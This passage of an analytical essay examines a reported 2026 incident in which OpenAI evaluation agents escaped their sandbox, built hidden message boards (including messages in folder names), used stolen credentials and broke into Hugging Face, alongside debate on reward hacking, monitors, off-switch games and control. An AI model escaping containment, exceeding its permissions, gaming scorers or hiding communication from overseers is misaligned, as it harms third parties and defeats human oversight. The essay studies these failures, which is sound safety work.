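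Some of the reasoning resembles the coffee robot's calculation. One agent considered tampering with the scoring process. It estimated that tampering would help in less than 5 per cent of cases, while the risk of ruining its own result might be more than 20 per cent, and it dropped the idea. Its stated reasons at that point did not include whether tampering was allowed.

### What had training rewarded?

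In OpenAI's own diagnosis, training played a large role. The company identified four patterns of misbehaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the website offered no way to set one. It took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

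The unauthorised communication has a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to divide tasks among several agents, using a tool it provides. It believes that the models generalised from this to communicating without the tool. In the run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, rose sharply. The research model had also trained while an earlier message board was available. Staff had noticed the board but missed its importance.

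OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed to what happened in July, and outsiders haven't been able to check its analysis of the training. If that analysis is right, the objective failed before the sandbox did. In training, agents exploited gaps in what OpenAI rewarded, and the rewards strengthened the agents' tendency to act outside their permitted limits. In July that tendency persisted even though it was no longer rewarded. This would be reward hacking that led to something like goal misgeneralisation.

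LeCun could reply that a hacking test full of impossible tasks is a peculiar place to look for normal behaviour. OpenAI itself calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of events. The ExploitGym researchers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be hacked through the named flaw. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

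(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Impossible tasks clearly mattered a great deal, but the test didn't have to involve hacking. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to break through its restrictions to get them. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it. Both agents had ordinary office or research tasks, and the trouble began when those tasks became impossible.

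An objective can make stopping more attractive. Suppose that solving a task earns 1 point and giving up earns 0. Cheating with a 2 per cent chance of success earns 0.02 points on average, more than giving up. If the agent earns 0.3 points for correctly reporting that a task is broken, cheating scores higher on average only when its chance of success is above 30 per cent. OpenAI now uses graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

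Under this remedy, an agent with a 20 per cent chance of solving a hard but possible task would do better to call it broken, unless the grader can tell hard tasks from broken ones. In ExploitGym, even experts often find this difficult.

### Which agents refused?

A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues studied one that recognised the attack as malicious, and OpenAI quotes two more, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent kept using stolen credentials but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because it considered the ethical risk too great. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating someone to get past security. The first agent accepted the veto, and both remained part of the attack.

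But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent joined in. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Engineers could give agents a way to report problems, though most of the agents never considered reporting.

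Other agents could also persuade a reluctant agent to continue. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its user hadn't asked for anything like this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

Some agents gave up their own chances to help the rest by running experiments on their own environments that could end their runs, so that others would learn how the test worked. One agent, which still had a very large budget, agreed to stop early for such an experiment after others urged it to. It reasoned that its own chance of success was probably near zero.

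That explains why the agent had little to lose from the sacrifice, but not why it made it, since helping others added nothing to its own score. It may have learned to cooperate during multi-agent training, or it may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Either explanation would be a problem for a designer who reasons only from each agent's objective, because the group pursued aims that were in none of those objectives.

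The agents' motives also bear on instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials, and many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. One agent, which became a main coordinator of the attack, hoped that whatever it found might "help broader ecosystem". In the shutdown experiments, agents protected a single task, but here they gathered access because it might be useful. They still wanted that access to pass a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid human detection.

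### What would better isolation have changed?

LeCun is right that the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened if the sandboxes had worked. Better isolation might also have kept the agents from developing their main motive, because they learned about the scorer's supposed second check from material they found online. Keeping the agents apart from one another would also have mattered, since Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

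The design also had an ordinary weakness. All the agents shared a service that wasn't built to keep its users' activities separate, and they turned it into a message board without needing special permissions. But "horribly designed" overstates the evidence, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws.

A sandbox also has to withstand every agent inside it. Suppose that each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

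1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

An engineer who tested this sandbox with 100 agents would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no escape. And if the agents can communicate, the first to escape can tell the others how. OpenAI now wants several independent barriers, so that a single discovery isn't enough to get out.

Safeguards other than isolation might also have helped. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. These are impressive results for engineering control, and the second resembles the shutdown experiments, in which a clear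 instruction removed most of the resistance.

However, OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and nobody has repeated the test independently. A hundredfold reduction would also matter less in a large group. If it had applied equally to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to start the message board and one to find the first working credentials.

Isolation wouldn't have changed what the model had learned. The model would still have tried to get past the scorer from inside the sandbox, as it had with other tasks in training, and its developers would have been less likely to find out. This matters because companies don't intend to keep their agents in sandboxes. A useful agent needs access to email, code and the internet, and it will sometimes meet an impossible task there too. OpenAI rebuilt its isolation, but it also changed its training and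 stopped using the research model and others derived from it, which suggests that it didn't think the sandbox alone was at fault.

The critics describe such agents in almost the same words as LeCun. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying of AI systems that "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." LeCun concludes that people should build better sandboxes, while Hinton concludes that the systems may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people. The attack on Hugging Face supports Hinton's claim that systems may derive subgoals, since nobody had assigned the agents to break into the company. It does not support his claim that those subgoals may lead systems to want to get rid of people, since the agents showed no wish to harm anyone and a few held back from actions they thought would do damage.

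The incident also doesn't contradict LeCun's view that today's models are too weak to take over the world. According to 박, he said in Seoul that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. But a sandbox is software, so the containment he relies on has to hold in one of the two fields where he thinks AI is strongest.

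## Why might designers underestimate these risks?

OpenAI's engineers tested their sandbox before their agents broke out of it. Critics of engineering control expect capable engineers to keep making this kind of mistake. They think methods that work well for bridges and jet engines can mislead people building a machine that looks for ways around its safeguards.

### Random faults and faults found by searching

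Engineers who want to know how reliable a machine is often ask how likely several parts are to fail at once. Suppose the delivery robot has three safeguards against driving into people: the guardrail term in its cost, a monitor that checks every plan, and a second monitor from another company. Each misses 1 per cent of dangerous plans, independently of the others. The probability that all three miss the same plan is:

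0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

If the robot accidentally produced one dangerous plan a day, its makers could expect to wait about 2,700 years for one to get through.

But a planner compares many plans before it acts. If it examines a million dangerous plans, the probability that at least one gets past all three safeguards is:

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The safeguards are exactly as good as before, but a fast planner might get through a million plans in minutes.

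This calculation assumes that each plan is an independent chance to find a flaw, but real plans often resemble one another. If the million plans were variations on only 1,000 different ones, the probability would be about 0.1 per cent. The safeguards may also share a weakness, which would raise the probability. If all three rely on the same camera, and glare hides pedestrians from it in one dangerous plan out of 10,000, a search of about 10,000 such plans has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that all three safeguards miss.

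A planner chooses a flawed plan only if it scores best, so a planner that favours speed will not choose a dangerous plan that is slower than a safe one. The danger is greatest when the same feature makes a plan both harmful and high-scoring, as with a short cut through a crowd.

Adding a fourth independent safeguard that also misses 1 per cent of dangerous plans cuts the probability that one of the million plans gets through from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. The planner would have to examine 100 times as many plans to bring it back to 63 per cent. But it is hard to keep safeguards independent. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents inside its systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. A single break-in had therefore exposed part of the system meant to detect break-ins, although the tool had raised the alarm more than two and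 a half hours earlier.

Security engineers can reply that they have always planned for deliberate attacks, not just random faults, much as a bank designs its vault for burglars who look for the weakest wall. Many of them think OpenAI simply did this badly. The cybersecurity research firm IANS emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they don't think controlling capable agents is only a matter of applying thirty-year-old security methods.

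Unlike a bank guarding against burglars, an AI developer has a reason to give access to the agents it is trying to contain. OpenAI's agents needed to install software to do their work, so the company gave them access to a service that supplied it, and they got out through that service. This reply also changes the engineering position, because LeCun usually compares AI with cars and aircraft, whose parts don't look for weaknesses. Computer security would be a better model, since engineers in that field expect someone to attack each new defence.

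### Accidents in which every part works

Engineers who check each part can also miss harm that comes from the way parts interact. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts are tightly linked and interact in unexpected ways. The Hindustan Times article *Microsoft to FAA outage highlights the perils* applies his argument to a worldwide failure of Microsoft's email on November 12, 2026. A software bug, extra traffic after a network change and a shortage of working servers together caused the failure. Any one of these alone would probably have been manageable.

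Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emphasises that accidents can happen even when no part fails. For example, two delivery robots from different companies might meet in a hospital doorway. If each is programmed to wait until the other has passed, both will wait and nobody can get through. Both robots meet their specifications, so an engineer who tested either one alone would find nothing to repair. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations that run it.

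The first message board at OpenAI was partly an accident of this kind. The company had given its agents a shared login to the software service, and the agents used that login to leave each other requests. Some agents were also trying to break into the service, but the board itself relied on the login and file storage, which both worked as they should.

In *AI does not know what it doesn't know*, Nageswaran says he thinks networks of AI agents have both of Perrow's dangerous properties. He cites an experiment called *Agents of Chaos*, in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and the authority to act for their owners. The researchers documented 11 successes. Agents disclosed medical records and wiped email servers, and some got stuck in loops that used up resources for nine days. Nageswaran stresses that nobody had predicted these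 failures. However, because the researchers were attacking the agents, the experiment doesn't show how often such failures happen in normal use.

Some safeguards make a system more complicated. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal to have AI agents respond first when a company's software breaks, and to call a person only if they get stuck. He points out that this would put the most complex software people have ever built in charge of keeping other software working. LeCun's proposal for defensive AI systems that guard against other AI systems would have the same drawback.

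Perrow's argument doesn't establish how often accidents will happen, and commercial aviation became very safe despite its complexity. Engineers can also loosen the links between components. For example, OpenAI removed the shared software service from its research sandboxes after the attack. Interactions don't have to involve strategy either, since the robots in the doorway aren't trying to achieve anything by blocking it. The argument is most relevant to this debate when agents find a useful interaction and begin to exploit it, as they did with the message board.

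### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without doing anything harmful. Its developers can be about 95 per cent confident that it causes harm in fewer than one task in 1,000, because an agent with that failure rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5 per cent of the time:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This holds only if future tasks resemble the tests and the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. But models can sometimes recognise tests. If the agent recognised 90 per cent of the tasks as tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 300 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The developers could then claim only that it causes harm in fewer than about one task in 100. If it recognised every test, they would learn nothing from the clean record about its behaviour outside tests.

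Test results also go out of date. OpenAI says it designed its controls around its understanding of the threat at the time, but its models had since become better at hacking. It warns that several unrelated changes to a computer system over days or weeks can together open a gap that none would open alone.

Testers can search for gaps too. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its research systems repeatedly. If one plan in a million contains a gap, a tester who tries a million plans has the same 63 per cent chance of finding it as the planner, and can do so before the planner is running. The tester's job is harder because the tester has to find every gap, while the planner needs only one. If there were ten such gaps, a tester who tried a million plans would find them all only about 1 per cent of the time. Trying five million plans would raise that to about 93 per cent,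 so enough testing can overcome the disadvantage.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a related suggestion that LeCun made in 2019. He said that if AI systems become clever enough to defeat the objectives people set, people can build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that the judging network tends to be biased. If it stops learning, the other network settles on producing one kind of output. Similarly, an agent trained against a fixed safety checker could learn what the checker misses. The checker would have to keep learning, and someone would have to check its judgments.

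### Brakes, jetliners and corporations

LeCun expects designers to make mistakes and then correct them. In 2019 he supported this view with three comparisons, each of which leaves out something different.

LeCun's first comparison was with a car's brakes. A car does nothing to stop its driver from braking, so engineers can test the brakes on an empty road and expect them to work in traffic, whereas the coffee robot had a reason to disable its off switch. LeCun also mentioned seat belts and speed limits, which early cars and roads lacked. These examples weaken his comparison because they suggest that designers include the safeguards they find obvious and add others after people have died.

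His example of early jetliners, some of which lost their wings, is better because it concerns dangers that good engineers missed. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a Comet's fuselage in a water tank until it split, which showed that metal fatigue was to blame. Manufacturers then changed their designs. This worked because nobody could overlook a crash, the authorities could ground the remaining aircraft, and metal cracks in much the same way in a tank as in the air. An AI agent may behave differently under investigation, and its developers may not notice the first few failures.

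The failures also have to be survivable. Suppose it takes 20 serious failures to make a technology safe. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing damage that nobody can repair, the chance of such damage along the way is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

If the chance is one in 100,000 for each failure, the total is only about 0.02 per cent. LeCun would presumably choose a figure closer to this one, since he thinks existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change, which some people consider a near-existential threat although nobody designed companies to cause it. This is a fair counterexample to LeCun's claim, but it doesn't show which figure is right for AI.

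Corporations are LeCun's most useful comparison because, unlike brakes and wings, they look for loopholes in the laws that restrain them. Bengio said that very powerful corporations often act legally but immorally. Russell gave the example of fossil fuel companies, which began planning for global warming decades ago and then campaigned successfully to keep selling their products. LeCun himself said that attempts to correct corporations and governments occasionally fail, and he called this a more immediate existential threat than AI.

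He also pointed out that a designer can change a machine's objective directly, whereas a government can influence a company only from outside, through penalties and incentives. This is an advantage if the machine has an explicit objective and can't interfere with the change, but it helps less with a trained model, which contains no formula to edit. Designers may also have less time to respond than lawmakers do. Companies usually need time to exploit a loophole, so lawmakers can take years to close it, but OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board the day after testing resumed.

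### Facebook's wrong objective

Facebook is a real example of LeCun's cycle of mistake and repair. The company once chose posts to maximise clicks on links. Suppose 1,000 people see an informative headline, 20 click on it, and 18 of them are glad they did. Another 1,000 see a misleading headline, 50 click, and 5 are glad. A system that maximises clicks will choose the misleading headline, even though it satisfies far fewer people. Engineers who watch only the number of clicks will think the system is improving.

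LeCun said in the 2019 debate that Facebook had dropped this objective, limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts that friends had shared. He had also said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Russell replied that Facebook's system wasn't superintelligent but was extremely powerful, and that the company had still given it the wrong objective.

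Russell is right that competent engineers gave a powerful system a bad objective, so LeCun can't rely on engineers' good sense to prevent such mistakes. Facebook did notice and correct the problem, as LeCun says, but it could change the formula because its ranking system didn't try to stop anyone from changing it. Russell also suspected that the replacement was another fixed objective, and he said people couldn't switch the platform off because it belonged to a corporation designed to maximise profit. He therefore saw the company that ran the system as the main obstacle to fixing it.

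He also warned that some side effects are hard to measure. A government can measure and tax a factory's pollution, but it can't easily measure how much a recommendation system has changed what people want or believe. Designers who correct only the effects they can measure will probably underestimate the others.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The attack on Hugging Face did not come without warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own reports give the dates:

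| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
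| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the software service | Staff closed the known gaps and rebuilt the service |
| July 7 | No new warning | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity involving the service's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The response on July 5 would have been sensible after an ordinary break-in. Staff took the service offline, cancelled the stolen credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The engineers repaired the flaw but did not deal with the agents' reason for looking for another. The same kinds of agents returned to the same impossible tasks, with the habits they had acquired in training. On July 8 they regained access to the internet and built a new message board by hiding messages in folder names.

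OpenAI says that behaviour like this doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. This helps explain how one team could see agents sending messages and another could see a break-in, while nobody with the authority to stop the tests could connect the two. CyberScoop reports that the company later concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

These failures were visible, which supports part of the engineering position. The agents were also easy to notice on Hugging Face's systems. ThePrint's *OpenAI’s rogue agents are really terrible burglars* (2026) describes more than 17,000 separate actions and queries there and calls the agents "downright loud". But engineers can repair a visible failure only if they recognise what it means. The agents weren't trying to hide from the people who saw the warnings, yet those people underestimated what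 they saw.

OpenAI's monitors now page safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, the responders on June 27 would have needed a good reason to let the test continue. This change is useful as long as false alarms don't become so common that people stop taking them seriously.

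### When the company is in a hurry

Competition can lead a company to release a system too early even if its engineers have estimated the risk correctly. Suppose another month of testing would reduce the chance of a serious accident from 2 to 1 per cent, but would cost the company $50 million in lost sales. An accident would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. Testing would reduce the company's own expected accident losses by only $10 million, so it releases the system. But it would reduce total expected losses by $100 million, so waiting would be better for society as a whole.

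Deadlines can lead designers to underestimate risks, because people who want to release a product have a reason to accept the more reassuring reading of an ambiguous test. This is hard to prove in a particular case. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after responders found the break-in, but its reports don't state whether commercial pressure influenced that decision.

Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. In the example, a company that had to pay the full $10 billion would save $100 million on average by waiting, so it would wait. They also want standards for how the companies run themselves, to end what they see as a "move fast and break things" attitude. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, similarly blames a blind spot in AI policy as well as OpenAI's mistakes.

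After the attack, OpenAI postponed some training and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. A large enough accident can therefore outweigh the pressure to hurry, at least for a while, but the repair still comes after the failure.

### Does gradual change leave enough time?

Kapoor and Narayanan are also the best-known defenders of the view that people will have time to correct such mistakes. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which treats AI as a tool rather than a separate species that might become superintelligent. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) emphasise in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

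Their argument separates three stages, which the law journal Jotwell illustrates with legal research. A company invents a better language model, someone builds it into a tool for lawyers, and law firms eventually adopt the tool. Adoption is slow because firms have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. If the tool makes up court cases, the first few firms will probably discover this before thousands of others depend on it.

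This is a good reason to expect many faults to appear while their effects are still small, but Kapoor and Narayanan have since acknowledged its limits. In May 2026, they pointed out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. To defend against misuse, they therefore rely instead on making society more resilient by strengthening many separate protections.

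The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers, so slow adoption could not have protected anyone. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also accepted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. These concessions are substantial because critics attribute this kind of misjudgement to engineers.

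Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change. The behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reaction was fierce. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that methods of control can keep up with more capable agents if companies invest in those methods. This assumes more than their original claim did, because time to correct mistakes helps only if companies use it. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first observations in May and the attack.

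*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a published rebuttal, suggests that the essay it responds to is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right about some readers, but it wouldn't show that the essay is wrong.

### Do the critics imagine too perfect a planner?

Critics can make the opposite mistake by assuming that a machine will find the best possible plan. Zador made this point in the 2019 debate with an example. Someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could correctly answer 642 and −638, but few people would think of that. He thought the robot that kills people to protect the coffee was a similar solution, possible but neither natural nor likely.

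Zador's puzzle doesn't apply to a planner that compares every plan by its score, because such a planner doesn't favour natural plans. Language models are trained on human writing and tend to suggest what a person might suggest, so the puzzle does apply to them. They may never generate most of the million plans in the calculation about safeguards. This makes bizarre strategies less likely, but it doesn't rule out lying, cheating or breaking into computers, because people do these things too.

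The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from perfect planners. They misjudged how the scorer worked and interfered with each other. OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

But a group can search widely even if none of its members does. If 20,000 agents consider 50 plans each, they consider a million between them. Many would be repeats, because agents running on the same model tend to have the same ideas, so the true chance of finding a gap would be lower than 63 per cent. An engineer who assessed one agent at a time would still underestimate it.

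## How do critics get from unintended strategy to catastrophe, and what do they propose?

Critics who expect a catastrophe have to explain how AI agents could go from cheating on tests and breaking into another company's computers to ending civilisation. Their explanations differ. Russell blames fixed objectives, Bengio blames hidden goals, and Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares blame the whole practice of growing AI by training. They also propose different remedies.

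### Russell: machines that don't know what people want

Russell argues that people can't write down everything they care about, that a machine with a fixed objective will sacrifice whatever they left out, and that a capable machine will resist correction, as the coffee robot did. He therefore wants designers to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles he would use instead. Under these principles, the machine aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them ultimately from human behaviour.

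Russell and three colleagues worked out why this uncertainty might make a machine accept an off switch (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*). In their game, a robot wants what is good for a person but isn't sure whether its plan is good. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a score of 0, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

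Suppose the delivery robot finds nobody at the door and considers leaving the parcel beside the bins. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that this is worth 10 points to the customer, and a 30 per cent chance that it costs her 20 because the bin lorry is coming. If she always decides correctly, its expected scores are:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

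Waiting is best because the customer stops the robot only when the plan is bad. The robot treats her use of the off switch as information about what she wants. The coffee robot treated being switched off as a random event, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a robot never does better by waiting. LeCun's proposed drive to submit to humans would penalise a robot for disobeying, whereas a robot that learns from the switch has its own reason to wait for the customer's decision.

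That reason weakens if the customer makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. The table also shows a robot that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good:

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Act at once | Wait, if she is always right | Wait, if she is wrong 5% of the time | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 7.00 | 6.35 | 46% |
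| 99% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 9.40 | 2% |

The confident robot bypasses a customer who is wrong one time in twenty. Sometimes that is the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken makes the same calculation. If its designers never imagined that leaving a parcel by the bins could do harm, it may give that possibility no weight and calculate that asking gains nothing. The most serious difficulty with Russell's proposal is that it moves the gap from the objective to the robot's beliefs about what people might want.

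Yudkowsky has similarly objected that a machine that has learned all it can about human preferences may no longer be uncertain enough to keep deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the plan only from the person's decision. If the uncertain robot could instead disable its switch, look up the bin collection times with a 1 per cent error rate, and then decide for itself, it would score 7 − 0.13 = 6.87, more than the 6.35 it gets by waiting for a customer who is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

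Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then ask about everything or be unable to choose a plan. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. Engineers would also have to build this kind of uncertainty into a real system, and while they could write it into a planner, a language model has no line of code where it would go.

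### Bengio: prediction without a stake in the outcome

Bengio thinks the danger comes from agency that nobody specified. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and in doing so plausibly pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which favours answers that influence people over honest ones. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio warns that deceptive and self-preserving behaviour has become more common as AI systems have improved at reasoning and planning.

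Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system, which he calls Scientist AI, that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. The original design, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), combined a world model that generates theories with an inference machine that uses them to estimate how probable an answer is. The newer design has three stages.

The first stage rewrites the training data so that it distinguishes claims from facts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), when a company says its product is safe, the system records that the company said so and has to work out separately whether it's true. People can then ask the system what is true, not just what somebody would say.

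In the second stage, engineers train the Predictor to estimate the probability of statements, as close as possible to what ideal reasoning from the evidence would give. They never reward it for what happens after it makes a prediction. If they did, and kept whichever version was right most often, training could favour a version that announced a bank's collapse, because the announcement might start a run on the bank and make the prediction come true. Bengio's rule is meant to prevent this. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own announcements, but training does not reward it for causing them.

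In the third stage, ordinary code that people can inspect decides how to use the predictions. Suppose an AI agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates a 1 per cent chance of a serious outage if the agent installs the patch and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. The guardrail compares the odds on a logarithmic scale:

ln[(0.01/0.99) ÷ (0.001/0.999)] ≈ 2.3

If the designers have set the limit at 1, the guardrail blocks the patch.

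Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would lead to serious harm despite the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The argument for a tiny R is that a major disaster would require many wrong safety judgements that all fit together. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors. If a disaster requires 12 wrong judgements, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, R is one in a trillion. Even if C is 1,000, the bound, R times C, is one in a billion.

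The proof depends on C staying small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should, because nothing in training directly rewards dangerous predictions, but they don't measure it in a real network. If C were 100 billion, the same bound would be 10 per cent. The 12 errors may also share a cause. If the Predictor has wrongly learned that a certain chemical is harmless, it could get all 12 judgements wrong without any hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from their guarantee, along with misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. They specify what rewriting the training data must achieve but don't give a finished procedure.

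LeCun rejects the whole idea. In a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he wrote, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." But the Predictor does have a training objective, since engineers score it on how well it explains the data. A weather model is also useful without trying to bring about any particular weather. LeCun's objection is more convincing if "useful" means getting things done.

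Bengio has moved some way towards LeCun's approach. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that people could turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. An agent that picks the best action this way closely resembles LeCun's planner, with a world model, an objective and a guardrail. It also has the same problem, because a search through enough actions will tend to find those whose harm the Predictor underestimates. Bengio said that similar mathematics can give the agent the same kind of guarantee, but the published proof covers only the Predictor.

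*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if Scientist AI is feasible, so is an "Engineer AI" that designs devices and proves they are safe enough. Methods other than AI would check the proofs, but the proofs would still depend on an accurate world model.

It is also unclear whether Scientist AI would arrive in time. Bengio told Wiblin that it could reuse most of today's methods and data. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) is less encouraging about approaches of this type, most of which either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard approach. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, had raised about $35 million, but a full-scale model would cost billions. He thinks companies are too busy competing to try a different method, and he asks them above all not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation.

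He now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent that loss of control. Scientist AI wouldn't prevent a takeover by people, so he also wants a treaty under which countries develop advanced AI safely, don't use it to dominate others, and share the benefits.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: stop building it

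The bleakest version of the critique is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Those goals may be only loosely connected to what training rewarded, much as people evolved a taste for energy-rich food and then invented calorie-free sweeteners. They expect that a machine far more intelligent than people would use the world's resources for its own ends, and that people would die as a side effect.

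They reject LeCun's cycle of mistake and repair because fixes that engineers develop by studying AIs too weak to defeat humanity would then have to work on the first AI that is strong enough. If those fixes failed, nobody would be left to try again. The critics compare this, among other things, to space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't repair after launch. They conclude that governments should halt development by treaty and monitor powerful computer chips, with a limit that might be as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

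Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this argument needs a sudden leap in capability, which the book hardly defends. If progress is gradual, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, engineers will be able to test their fixes on many systems between a harmless one and an unbeatable one. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism. He also objected to the step from an AI with imperfect goals to one that kills everyone, and thought evolution was a poor analogy because developers can inspect and change what training produces.

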